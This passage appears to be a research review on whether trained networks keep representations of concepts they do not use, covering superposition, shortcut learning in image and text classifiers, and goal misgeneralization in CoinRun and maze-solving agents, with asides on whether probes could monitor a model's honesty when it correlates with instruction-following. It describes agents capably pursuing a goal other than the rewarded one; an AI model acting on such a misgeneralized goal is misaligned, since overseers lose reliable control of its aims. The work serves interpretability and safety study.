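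This method could produce false positives, such as reporting "Christmas" in every passage about December. The network avoided them with a negative bias, which cancels moderate interference when a word is absent. The bias also weakened the reconstruction of words that appeared in unusual contexts. For example, the network could not reconstruct "mbar", a unit of air pressure, without related words such as "barometric".

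The network is therefore least accurate about a word when the words that usually appear with it are missing, which is also when the difference between two correlated concepts matters most. In a footnote on the linear case, Prieto and colleagues point out that when the correlations in test data differ from those in training, interference no longer matches the signal as well. The interference that helped on ordinary passages then causes errors.

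### The effects of width and weight decay

The researchers first varied the number of dimensions in an artificial dataset of 12 concepts, correlated in a ring like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the concepts in a circle where neighbours shared directions, as a linear autoencoder would. With six to ten dimensions, it put pairs of concepts in opposite directions and used the ReLU to filter the interference. With 12 dimensions, each concept had its own direction.

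The Wikipedia words followed a similar pattern. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters, such as sports, names and verbs. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions. Some groups of words also separated with fewer dimensions than others. The months became nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still shared directions.

The clusters came back at 800 dimensions when the researchers added weight decay, a training method that penalises large weights. Filtering interference requires a direction of length about 1 for every word, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000 for 10,000 words. If words share directions as in PCA, the squared weights add up only to the number of dimensions, here 800. Weight decay therefore favours sharing, and many language models are trained with weight decay.

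Weight decay has a different effect when concepts are uncorrelated. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied weight decay in an autoencoder whose concepts were independent and differed in frequency. With strong weight decay, the network represented the frequent concepts and dropped most of the rare ones. With weak weight decay, it kept far more of the rare concepts in superposition. In both studies weight decay pushed the network towards smaller weights, which it reached by sharing directions when concepts were correlated and by dropping concepts when they were not.

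### Clustering is not loss

Words with similar directions can still be distinguished. In one of the Wikipedia autoencoders, no two months had directions at right angles, yet a linear decoder trained to recover the months had an R² of 0.98.

Clusters don't show that the network has kept a distinction either. Prieto and colleagues found meaningful clusters even when they looked only at words with an R² below 0.3. With 200 dimensions, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups within a larger cluster of scientific words, although the network could only partly reconstruct many of the words in them. It had placed a word near words it often appears with, but hadn't kept enough information to tell reliably whether that word was present. A map of directions looks much the same whether or not the network has kept a distinction, so a researcher has to test whether each concept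 can be recovered.

A test for whether a network keeps concepts distinct has to suit the way the network encodes them. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, the researchers found 522 words that overlapped with others but that a linear decoder could recover at an R² threshold of 0.5. Only a nonlinear decoder could recover another 4,073 words, so a linear test would have missed them. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding directions in a trained network, can add another error by merging correlated concepts that the network keeps separate.

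Some geometric patterns don't come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to determine whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, because the task required coordinates. From this map, a linear probe could predict the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training.

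### Entanglement with room to spare

Correlated concepts can also become mixed in a network that has enough dimensions. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 variational autoencoders on images of simple objects. These models compress an image into a few numbers and learn to generate images from them. Each had ten dimensions, more than the number of properties that varied in the images. The training methods were designed to give each property its own dimension, but the researchers introduced a correlation between two properties, such as an object's size and the angle of view.

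They first proved that training favours models that mix correlated properties. A variational autoencoder normally assumes that its internal numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on, vary independently. If one number stood for size alone and another for angle alone, the model would generate every combination of the two, including those that are rare or missing in the training data. It would therefore fit the data less well than a model that mixed size and angle.

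The proof shows that the gap between the model's fit and the best possible fit equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the properties, p*(c), and the distribution that the model implies, pθ(c). This divergence measures mismatch and is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. If each property has its own number, the properties are independent in pθ(c). They are not independent in p*(c), so the divergence is above 0. A model that mixes the properties can reduce it to 0.

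The theorem assumes that a smooth, reversible function connects the properties to the internal numbers. Because the function is reversible, the mixed representation loses nothing. Suppose that two properties, a and b, have bell-shaped distributions with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.96. A model can fit them perfectly with two independent numbers of variance 1:

z₁ = (a + b) / (1.4√2) and z₂ = (a − b) / (0.2√2)

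We can recover both properties, since a = (1.4z₁ + 0.2z₂)/√2 and b = (1.4z₁ − 0.2z₂)/√2. But raising z₁ raises both, and the directions for reading a and b are almost parallel. The properties are entangled, whereas the two-dimensional linear autoencoder lost the difference between them entirely.

The experiments agreed with the theory. The researchers scored how strongly two properties shared internal numbers, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. The table gives averages over 180 models for each level of correlation between size and angle.

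| Correlation in training | Size and angle | Median of other pairs | Size and angle after repair with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weakest | 0.13 | 0.09 | Not reported |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 | Not reported |

The effect was smaller on two other image datasets, where the strongest correlation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. Standard measures of disentanglement, which average over all the properties, did not reveal the problem.

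The researchers tested one model on images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. The model reconstructed the images correctly. Its internal numbers for them also continued the pattern set by the training images, which suggests that it had kept size and angle as separate quantities even though it stored them in mixed form.

The repair in the last column is further evidence that the distinction was present. Träuble and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression from the two mixed numbers to size and angle. They then replaced the mixed numbers with the regression's predictions. With the strongest correlation, this removed most of the extra entanglement, and 10,000 labels lowered the score only slightly more, to 0.15. The linear repair sometimes failed when a property had no natural order, as with colour,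 or when the correlation was spread over more than two numbers. A nonlinear version helped in these cases.

The researchers also trained the models on pairs of images that differed in a single property, and many of the models separated the properties almost perfectly.

### How far these results apply to language models

Language models seem to be short of dimensions. Liu and colleagues note that they must represent more than 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) in at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined four families of open models and found strong superposition. As the models got wider, their errors also fell roughly as the toy model predicted. However, as Shi and colleagues point out, this analysis treated each token as a concept and looked only at the final part of the model, which turns activations into predictions. It did not measure more abstract concepts such as honesty.

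Correlations also seem to shape the geometry of language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. They proved that this pattern produces a circle of months in simple word-embedding models, and their predictions also matched large language models. Prieto and colleagues found a similar circle, and clusters of related words, in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. They had trained it to report which words had already appeared in a text, so its task was still close to reconstruction.

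The circle of months persisted when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They proved that this happens when an underlying variable controls how often words occur together. For months, that variable could be the time of year, which also affects words such as "snow" and "harvest". Honesty and obedience may also have shared causes, such as an ordinary, cooperative conversation. If so, removing the examples in which they appear together may do little to separate their directions. But overlapping directions can still be easy to tell apart, as they are for the months.

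It is harder to predict whether a language model would lose such a difference altogether. In the linear example, the difference competed with a concept given an illustrative variance of 0.5. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, it would compete with roughly the 4,000th-largest component, whose variance could be far below 0.04. Rarity could also help preserve the difference, since seldom-active concepts stayed separate in experiments by Elhage and colleagues, though they call it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks. Weight decay and the large number of concepts make losing the difference more likely.

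Language models also have a different objective, predicting text, so a difference is worth storing if it improves predictions, even if its variance is small. An instruction to lie appears in few conversations but changes the reply completely, so representing it greatly improves predictions in those conversations. Whether a reply states what the model itself believes may have much less effect on the next word. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that the result for correlated concepts in general depends on the data distribution and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

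## Does a network that relies on a shortcut still represent what it ignores?

Theory does not settle whether a trained network keeps a distinction that seldom affects its outputs, but researchers can test this in image classifiers. They correlate two properties in the training images, train a network, and then try to read each property from its activations. Experiments published in 2020 and 2022 seemed to give opposite answers. In the 2020 experiments, training suppressed the property that the network did not use, while in the 2022 experiments that property remained almost intact.

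### When an easy feature suppresses a harder one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained the image networks AlexNet and ResNet-50, and fitted linear probes to the upper layers before and after training to see how well each property could be decoded. All three could be partly decoded from the untrained networks, colour most easily, then shape, then texture. After they trained a network to recognise one property while the others varied independently, that property could be decoded more accurately than before and the other two less accurately, though still better than chance.

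They then made two properties perfectly correlated, so that, for example, every triangle was red. Either property was now enough to give the right label. Training favoured the one that had been easier to decode from the untrained network, which meant colour over shape and shape over texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the other property could be decoded less accurately using a probe after training than before, even though it was just as useful for the task.

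A second experiment gave the harder feature an advantage. Each input was a list of 32 bits. The first 16 contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 contained a hard one, which requires XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, so neither bit alone predicts the result. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature did, from 50% to 100%. Even when the easy feature matched only 80% of the labels, a five-layer network relied on it more than on the hard one.

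Probes on the last hidden layer could read the hard feature reliably only in networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. The probes could still recover the value of a single input about 80% of the time, even when the feature it belonged to did not predict the label. So by that layer, the networks that relied on the easy feature still had some information about the raw inputs but had lost any usable information about their XOR, which was the hard feature.

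### When the ignored feature survives

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their main test was Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, in which the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 (5%) show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. They also made a version without these images, in which bird and background were perfectly correlated, and a balanced version in which the two were unrelated. Their network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

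They scored the network by its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. A network that relied only on the background would score 0%. They then tested the same network on birds against plain grey backgrounds.

| Training images | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
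| Background matches bird in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in all images | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When bird type and background were perfectly correlated in the training data, the network scored 38.4% on its worst group, which is below chance. Yet it recognised the birds against grey almost as well as a network that had never seen a misleading background. It could tell the birds apart, but the background often overrode that information.

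The network's internal scores for each class show how this happened. In the network trained on Waterbirds, the score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a duck adds 2 points to "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird". On a grey background, the score is 2 and it answers correctly. So the network did use the distinction between birds, but it gave the background too much weight. The results were similar when the researchers had the network classify the background, with the bird as the shortcut. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in the training data, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on full images and 92.7% once the bird was removed.

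If the problem lies in the last layer's weights, changing them should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rest of the trained network and fitted a new last layer on held-out images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. The new layer is in effect a linear probe trained on decorrelated data, except that its prediction is the network's output. With about 500 such images, worst-group accuracy on the standard version of Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background no longer helped as much on ordinary images.

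*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training methods designed to resist shortcuts produce better representations. One of them, group DRO, trains the whole network to reduce its error on the worst group. It scored 90.6% on Waterbirds, against 68.8% for ordinary training. With the last layer of both networks retrained, group DRO scored 90% and ordinary training 91.1%. Across the paper's image and text datasets, none of the special methods kept an advantage of more than 1 or 2 points after retraining. Group DRO had mostly improved the last layer, and ordinary training had learned the core features about as well.

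### How much came from pretraining?

Hermann and Lampinen trained their networks from scratch, but the Waterbirds networks had already learned from ImageNet and may have been able to distinguish the birds before they saw any Waterbirds images. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out either the ImageNet pretraining or the training on Waterbirds. They did the same with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Gender is the shortcut, because 94% of the blond people are women.

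| Dataset | Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained on the dataset | Worst group before retraining the last layer | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | Yes | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | No | Yes | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| Waterbirds | Yes | No | – | 88.7% |
| CelebA | Yes | Yes | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA | No | Yes | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| CelebA | Yes | No | – | 73.1% |

Most of the success on Waterbirds came from pretraining on ImageNet. A network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% once it was given a new last layer, while one trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9%, little better than guessing. Izmailov and colleagues obtained a similar figure for ImageNet features alone and concluded that Waterbirds should not be a main test of what networks learn. The 94.0% on grey backgrounds therefore shows that training with a perfect shortcut did not destroy a distinction the network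 probably already had, but it is poor evidence that a network would learn that distinction under the same conditions.

The evidence of learning is stronger on CelebA. In a network that had not been pretrained, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, so the network had learned about hair colour from the same photographs that led it to rely on gender. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the datasets to the small size of Waterbirds. The correlation between hair colour and gender in CelebA is also imperfect, since about 1% of the images show blond men.

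Retraining only the last layer does not always recover as much as training the whole network. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images whose original textures had been replaced. A network trained on those images from the start reached 81.4%. The ordinary network's final features evidently contained some information about shape, but either too little or in a form that a linear layer could not use consistently.

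### Pairs of images without pretraining

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with networks that started from random weights. The top half of each image showed an easily recognised 0 or 1 from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The bottom half showed one item from a harder pair: a 7 or 9 from MNIST, a coat or dress from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, or a car or truck from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The bottom half always determined the label, and the top half matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

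When the match was perfect, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on their worst group. The researchers then trained a linear probe on balanced images to read the bottom half from the networks' final features. The probe did well for the digits and the clothes but failed for the cars and trucks. When the match was 95% or 99%, it succeeded on all three pairs, with accuracy close to that of a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

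Features learned for one kind of image can be useful for another, so a probe can succeed even if the network learned nothing about the bottom half. As a check, the researchers trained networks on the top digits only and probed them in the same way. The probes still classified the bottom half with 92.5% accuracy for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles, where guessing gives 50%.

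The networks trained on both halves with a perfect match did clearly better than the check only for digits, at 99%. For clothes they did about as well as the check, so the probe's success there came from general-purpose features. A monitor could still use those features to tell coats from dresses, however they arose. For vehicles, the features held little that a monitor could use. The probe was linear and read only the final features, so information about the vehicles may have remained elsewhere in the network or in another form. Even so, the vehicle result is the closest to Hermann and Lampinen's, since both involve a network without pretraining, a strong and simple shortcut, and a core feature that is much harder to learn.

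### Why a small share of exceptions matters

The networks learned to distinguish cars from trucks when the match was 99%, but not when it was 100%. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) give a mathematical reason in *Complexity Matters*. Training changes a network's weights in response to its remaining errors, so the network can learn a core feature only from errors that the shortcut leaves behind.

Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a proportion λ of the examples, and the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible but nothing else. It then gives the correct answer a probability of λ when the shortcut is right and 1 − λ when it is wrong. The average gap between these probabilities and certainty is

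λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

A network that had learned nothing would give every correct answer a probability of ½, leaving a gap of ½. The shortcut therefore multiplies the training signal for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ).

| Shortcut agrees with the label | Remaining signal for the core feature |
|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 100% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 98% | 8% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

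In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, instruction-following agreed with honesty in 98% of cases, so a network that had already learned to check for instructions would get only about 8% of the usual signal about honesty. It could still learn about honesty, but more slowly. If the two agreed in every case, there would be no signal, and honesty would be recoverable only if pretraining or some other task had already taught the network to represent it.

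Qiu and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a set of inputs contained an odd or even number of −1s. A similar rule over fewer inputs served as the shortcut. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks eventually learned the intended rule perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with it 99% of the time. Learning took longer when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the intended rule, and with limited data this delay led to worse final performance. Their theory also suggests that a small network may never learn the intended rule, because neurons that have learned the shortcut stop responding to anything else.

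This helps explain why Hermann and Lampinen's networks lost the XOR feature, since they trained on only 256 examples. The training method may also have contributed. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that networks rely less on a shortcut when each update uses a small random batch of examples. Their theory predicts that updates based on the whole training set favour the shortcut, and Hermann and Lampinen trained their XOR networks that way. But the theory assumes the network already has separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, so it can't explain how a network comes to represent the core feature.

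Shortcut and core features seem to occupy separate parts of a network. Qiu and colleagues found that some neurons specialised in the shortcut and others in the core feature, and that retraining the last layer worked by reducing the weight on the shortcut neurons. The shortcut neurons persisted even after the network learned the core feature, especially when the correlation was strong. A network may therefore still represent the shortcut after it stops making errors caused by it.

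### When the labels favour the shortcut

In Waterbirds the labels follow the bird exactly, while the background is wrong 5% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that this made recovery easier than it often would be. They analysed a two-layer linear network that can predict a label from a core feature, a shortcut, or a mixture. Let η²core be the variance of the noise in the link between the core feature and the label, and η²spu the variance of the noise in the link between the shortcut and the label. The mixture with the smallest training error gives the core feature a weight of

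α = η²spu / (η²core + η²spu)

If the core noise is 1 and the shortcut noise is 4, the core feature gets a weight of 0.8; if the noise levels are swapped, it gets 0.2. In the second case, a retrained last layer would have to multiply the network's output by about 5 to restore the core feature to full strength, which would also amplify the shortcut's contribution. Ye and colleagues proved that retraining comes close to the best possible error when the core noise is much smaller than the shortcut noise, but can do much worse when the core noise is much larger.

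They tested this on Waterbirds by changing some of the labels while keeping the disagreement between label and background at 5%. They compared an ImageNet network before and after training on these images, retraining the last layer in each case. With correct labels, training on Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. With 10% of the labels wrong, it reduced accuracy by 5.5 points, so training had weakened a distinction that the pretrained network already represented. The harm began when about 6% of the labels were wrong, just above the 5% of images in which the background disagreed with the label. Freezing part of the pretrained representation raised accuracy with 10% wrong labels from 87.6% to 92.4%. Even without freezing, the 87.6% accuracy shows that the network still represented the distinction, though less clearly.

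The effect of labelling errors depends on whether they are random. Suppose human raters judge the honesty of the 1,000 answers. If they make mistakes at random, the labels become less correlated with both honesty and instruction-following, so honesty remains the better predictor. But if they judge the 980 ordinary answers correctly and mistake obedience for honesty in more than 10 of the 20 mixed ones, instruction-following predicts their labels better than honesty does. Training on these labels could then weaken the network's representation of honesty, even though only about 1% of them are wrong.

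We can't predict which feature a network will use from noise alone. In the XOR experiment, the network preferred the easy feature, which was wrong in 20% of examples, to the hard one, which was wrong in 10%. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain such cases by a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. When they made the shortcut's signal 64 times stronger than the core feature's, nonlinear networks relied too much on the shortcut, even though it predicted only 85% of the labels, compared with 90% for the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks showed almost none of it, which may be why the linear theory of Ye and colleagues doesn't capture it.

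In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and it relied more on the larger shape. On Waterbirds, networks recognised birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches of the background. These experiments tested which feature determined the networks' answers, but not whether the other feature could still be read from their activations.

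### Text classifiers and recent tests

The same pattern appears in text. Kirichenko and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, to identify toxic comments. In the training data, toxic comments mentioned demographic groups such as women or Muslims more often than other comments did. The researchers removed the exceptions, so that every toxic comment mentioned such a group and no other comment did. The classifier scored 8.4% on its worst group because it treated the mention of a demographic group as toxic. Retraining its last layer on balanced comments raised the score to 66.5%. A classifier trained with the exceptions included reached 70.1% after retraining. BERT had therefore kept most of its ability to represent toxicity, even though its answers had depended almost entirely on the shortcut. As with Waterbirds, the network may have learned the distinction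 in pretraining.

These recoveries depended on balanced examples. Some later work reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the new examples had the same imbalance as the training data, which would mean that a developer could remove a shortcut without knowing what it was. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using ResNet-50 and BERT on four standard datasets, including Waterbirds and the toxic comments. Retraining gave no improvement when the new examples were as imbalanced as the old ones. The methods that had seemed to work without information about the groups had balanced them indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples the network got wrong. So another 1,000 answers from the same source would not help the honesty detector unless the developer gave more weight to the mixed ones.

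The new examples should also be ones the network has not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused balanced training examples, worst-group accuracy on the toxic comments was 58.0%, compared with 70.1% for held-out examples. They found the reason on Waterbirds, where images with the wrong background produced different activations if the network had already trained on them. A probe fitted to those training images learns a pattern that new images don't follow, and can miss a distinction that the network represents.

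Hill and colleagues also looked for neural collapse, a more drastic kind of loss in which training makes the activations of all the training examples in a class converge on a single point. If the collapse were complete, the activations would not distinguish a duck on water from a duck in a forest. Neural collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on any of the four datasets, although the researchers leave open whether it would occur with longer training.

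## Can an agent fail to represent the goal it was rewarded for?

Image classifiers often keep usable information about a property that their answers don't depend on, especially when pretraining has already taught them to recognise it. Game-playing agents often have no such pretraining and learn from scratch on a single game. If an agent can collect every reward without recognising the object that brings the reward, training may never teach it to recognise that object.

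### Running past the coin

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions, some outcomes bring a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun. The player starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so there are too many for an agent to memorise.

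Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still played competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal of getting the coin.

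The researchers call this goal misgeneralization: an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. An agent that falls into a pit has a different problem, a failure of capability. To separate the two formally, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) η(d)

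Here R is a possible goal, d is a fixed set of reactions to what is nearby, and η is the probability assigned beforehand to each goal or set of reactions. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. In a simple grid maze, the negative logarithms of p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) were 14.1 and 30 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, so the goal-directed explanation fitted far better. For paths that mostly wandered at random, they were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the explanation based on fixed reactions.

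This definition concerns only behaviour. When an agent runs past the coin, its network may have lost the information about the coin or may have kept it without using it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies another behavioural test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if, had another action guaranteed the same outcome, it would have had no reason to prefer the action it took. The CoinRun agent keeps running right even with the coin directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. This test also leaves open whether the network represents the coin.

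When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply, and it fell further as they raised the share. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. Such an agent must represent the coin, since its actions depend on where the coin is.

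Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues estimated an agent would if it could not see the coin. The coin may therefore have slightly influenced their actions, which would require at least some representation of it.

The network has two outputs that share most of its layers. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. They also replaced the end wall with one that the character could pass through. The agent ran through this wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value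 being at the wall. However, the shared layers could still represent the coin even if an output doesn't use that information.

### Asking for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied whether an agent could detect the displaced coin and ask for help before missing it. They trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and an expert on levels with the coin placed at random. Both learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Langosco and colleagues had also used. The weak agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, generated from 1,000 seeds (numbers the game uses to create levels). Whenever a trigger made it ask for help, the expert chose its next action.

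Five triggers used the weak agent's uncertainty about what to do. One had the agent ask for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Two more triggers used an anomaly detector, which learned what ordinary training levels look like and scored how far each new observation differed from them. The detector's input was the raw image in one trigger and activations from the weak agent's penultimate layer in the other.

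The agent did better with any of the triggers than with no help. But an agent that asked for help at random moments, equally often, clearly beat the five uncertainty triggers and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. The uncertainty triggers mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest the agent may have detected that there was no coin there. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended as soon as the character reached the coin beside that wall, so the agent had no experience of staying there.

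To find out how much better a trigger could be, the researchers trained two helper policies directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. Both did far better than any of the triggers, but they chose the expert's action at different times.

| What the helper policy received | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
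|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Weak agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given the raw image consistently asked when the coin appeared in the middle of a level, while the one given the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues say this suggests that the agent's internal state "does not represent the coin at all", and that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward.

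### Does the helper's behaviour show that the coin is missing?

The helper that used the agent's features may have learned a shortcut of its own. The coin was on a ledge in a sizeable share of the helper's training data, so asking near ledges worked well. The helper could therefore have ignored the coin, just as the weak agent had because going right was enough. Ignoring the coin does not show, in either case, that it was missing from the input.

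The other helper is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. It was trained for the same purpose and did use the coin, so the coin was probably harder to extract from the agent's features than from the image. This does not show that the features contain no trace of it.

The helper asked more than twice as often when the coin was absent as when it was present. If the features had been statistically unrelated to the coin's presence, the two rates would have been about equal. The features therefore carried some information correlated with the coin, though this could have been about the terrain or the character's position in the level.

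The failure of the anomaly detectors also doesn't show that the agent's activations lack information about the coin. The detector that received the raw image barely beat the uncertainty triggers, although the coin was visible in the image. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is because the coin takes up too few pixels. A detector can evidently miss a coin in its input, so the same kind of detector could miss information about the coin in the agent's activations.

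The experiment also covers only one game and one training algorithm. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert in a follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments, and no method was consistently best. They attribute the methods' limited performance to the simple kind of policy used, which is a different explanation from a missing representation.

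### Looking inside the agent

The researchers could test this directly by training a probe on the weak agent's activations. They could generate pairs of images that differ only in whether a coin is present, with the coin at many places along the level, and test the probe on levels not used to train it. They would need to try every layer, because a network can detect an object in an early layer and discard the information in a later one. They would also need to compare the results with those from an untrained network, since Hermann and Lampinen's probes could partly decode properties even before training.

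*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) shows why a probe's accuracy on a trained network should be compared with its accuracy on an untrained one. The study trained agents to hide from a seeker, then used a linear probe to test whether their mid-level features revealed the seeker. In the basic game, the probe was right 90.83% of the time, compared with 76.83% for an untrained network. In a variant with a faster hider and a different reward, the figures were 78.08% and 72.23%. Most of the accuracy in that variant was available before training, so the 78% figure alone might overstate what the agents had learned.

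For CoinRun, the closest work uses feature visualisation, which finds the images that most strongly activate a part of the network. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a network on the original game, where the coin is always at the end. In the third of its five convolutional layers (layers that detect visual patterns), they found a direction in the activations that responded strongly to coins. This direction also affected the critic, which estimates the chance of success. When a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall resembled a coin, the estimate rose from 95% to 98%.

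So an agent can develop a coin detector even when the coin never moves. But when other researchers moved the coin, the same network ignored it and ran to the end of the level. On these levels, coins now appeared in several features, often together with saws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may explain some of the change. The original detector may have responded to a coin beside a wall rather than to coins in general. A probe trained on coins in many places could test this.

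### A maze agent that tracks the cheese it ignores

A related game gives stronger evidence. Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these agents in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and went towards the corner in many of the others.

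"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" studies an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had activations that showed where the cheese was. The researchers replaced these activations with ones from a different maze and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. That action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often made the agent go to the matching part of the maze.

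This agent represented the cheese and sometimes acted on it, though it ignored the cheese in other mazes. A missing representation alone therefore can't explain why it failed to reach the cheese. However, the channels tracked the cheese imperfectly. In another test, replacing their activations changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere and 0.88% when it was in the same place.

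The training also differed from CoinRun in that the cheese had appeared anywhere within a 5 × 5 area, so the agent had a reason to learn its exact position. Langosco and colleagues had trained other agents with the cheese always in the corner square or within a 2 × 2 area. These agents ignored cheese placed elsewhere, but Mini and colleagues left them out of their analysis. They are the closest equivalent of the CoinRun agent, so probing them would be more informative.

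### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies help explain which goals agents learn, mostly by observing their behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained some agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained others on two objects in succession. For 276 pairs of objects, they then recorded which one each agent reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, so the preferences were fairly consistent. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

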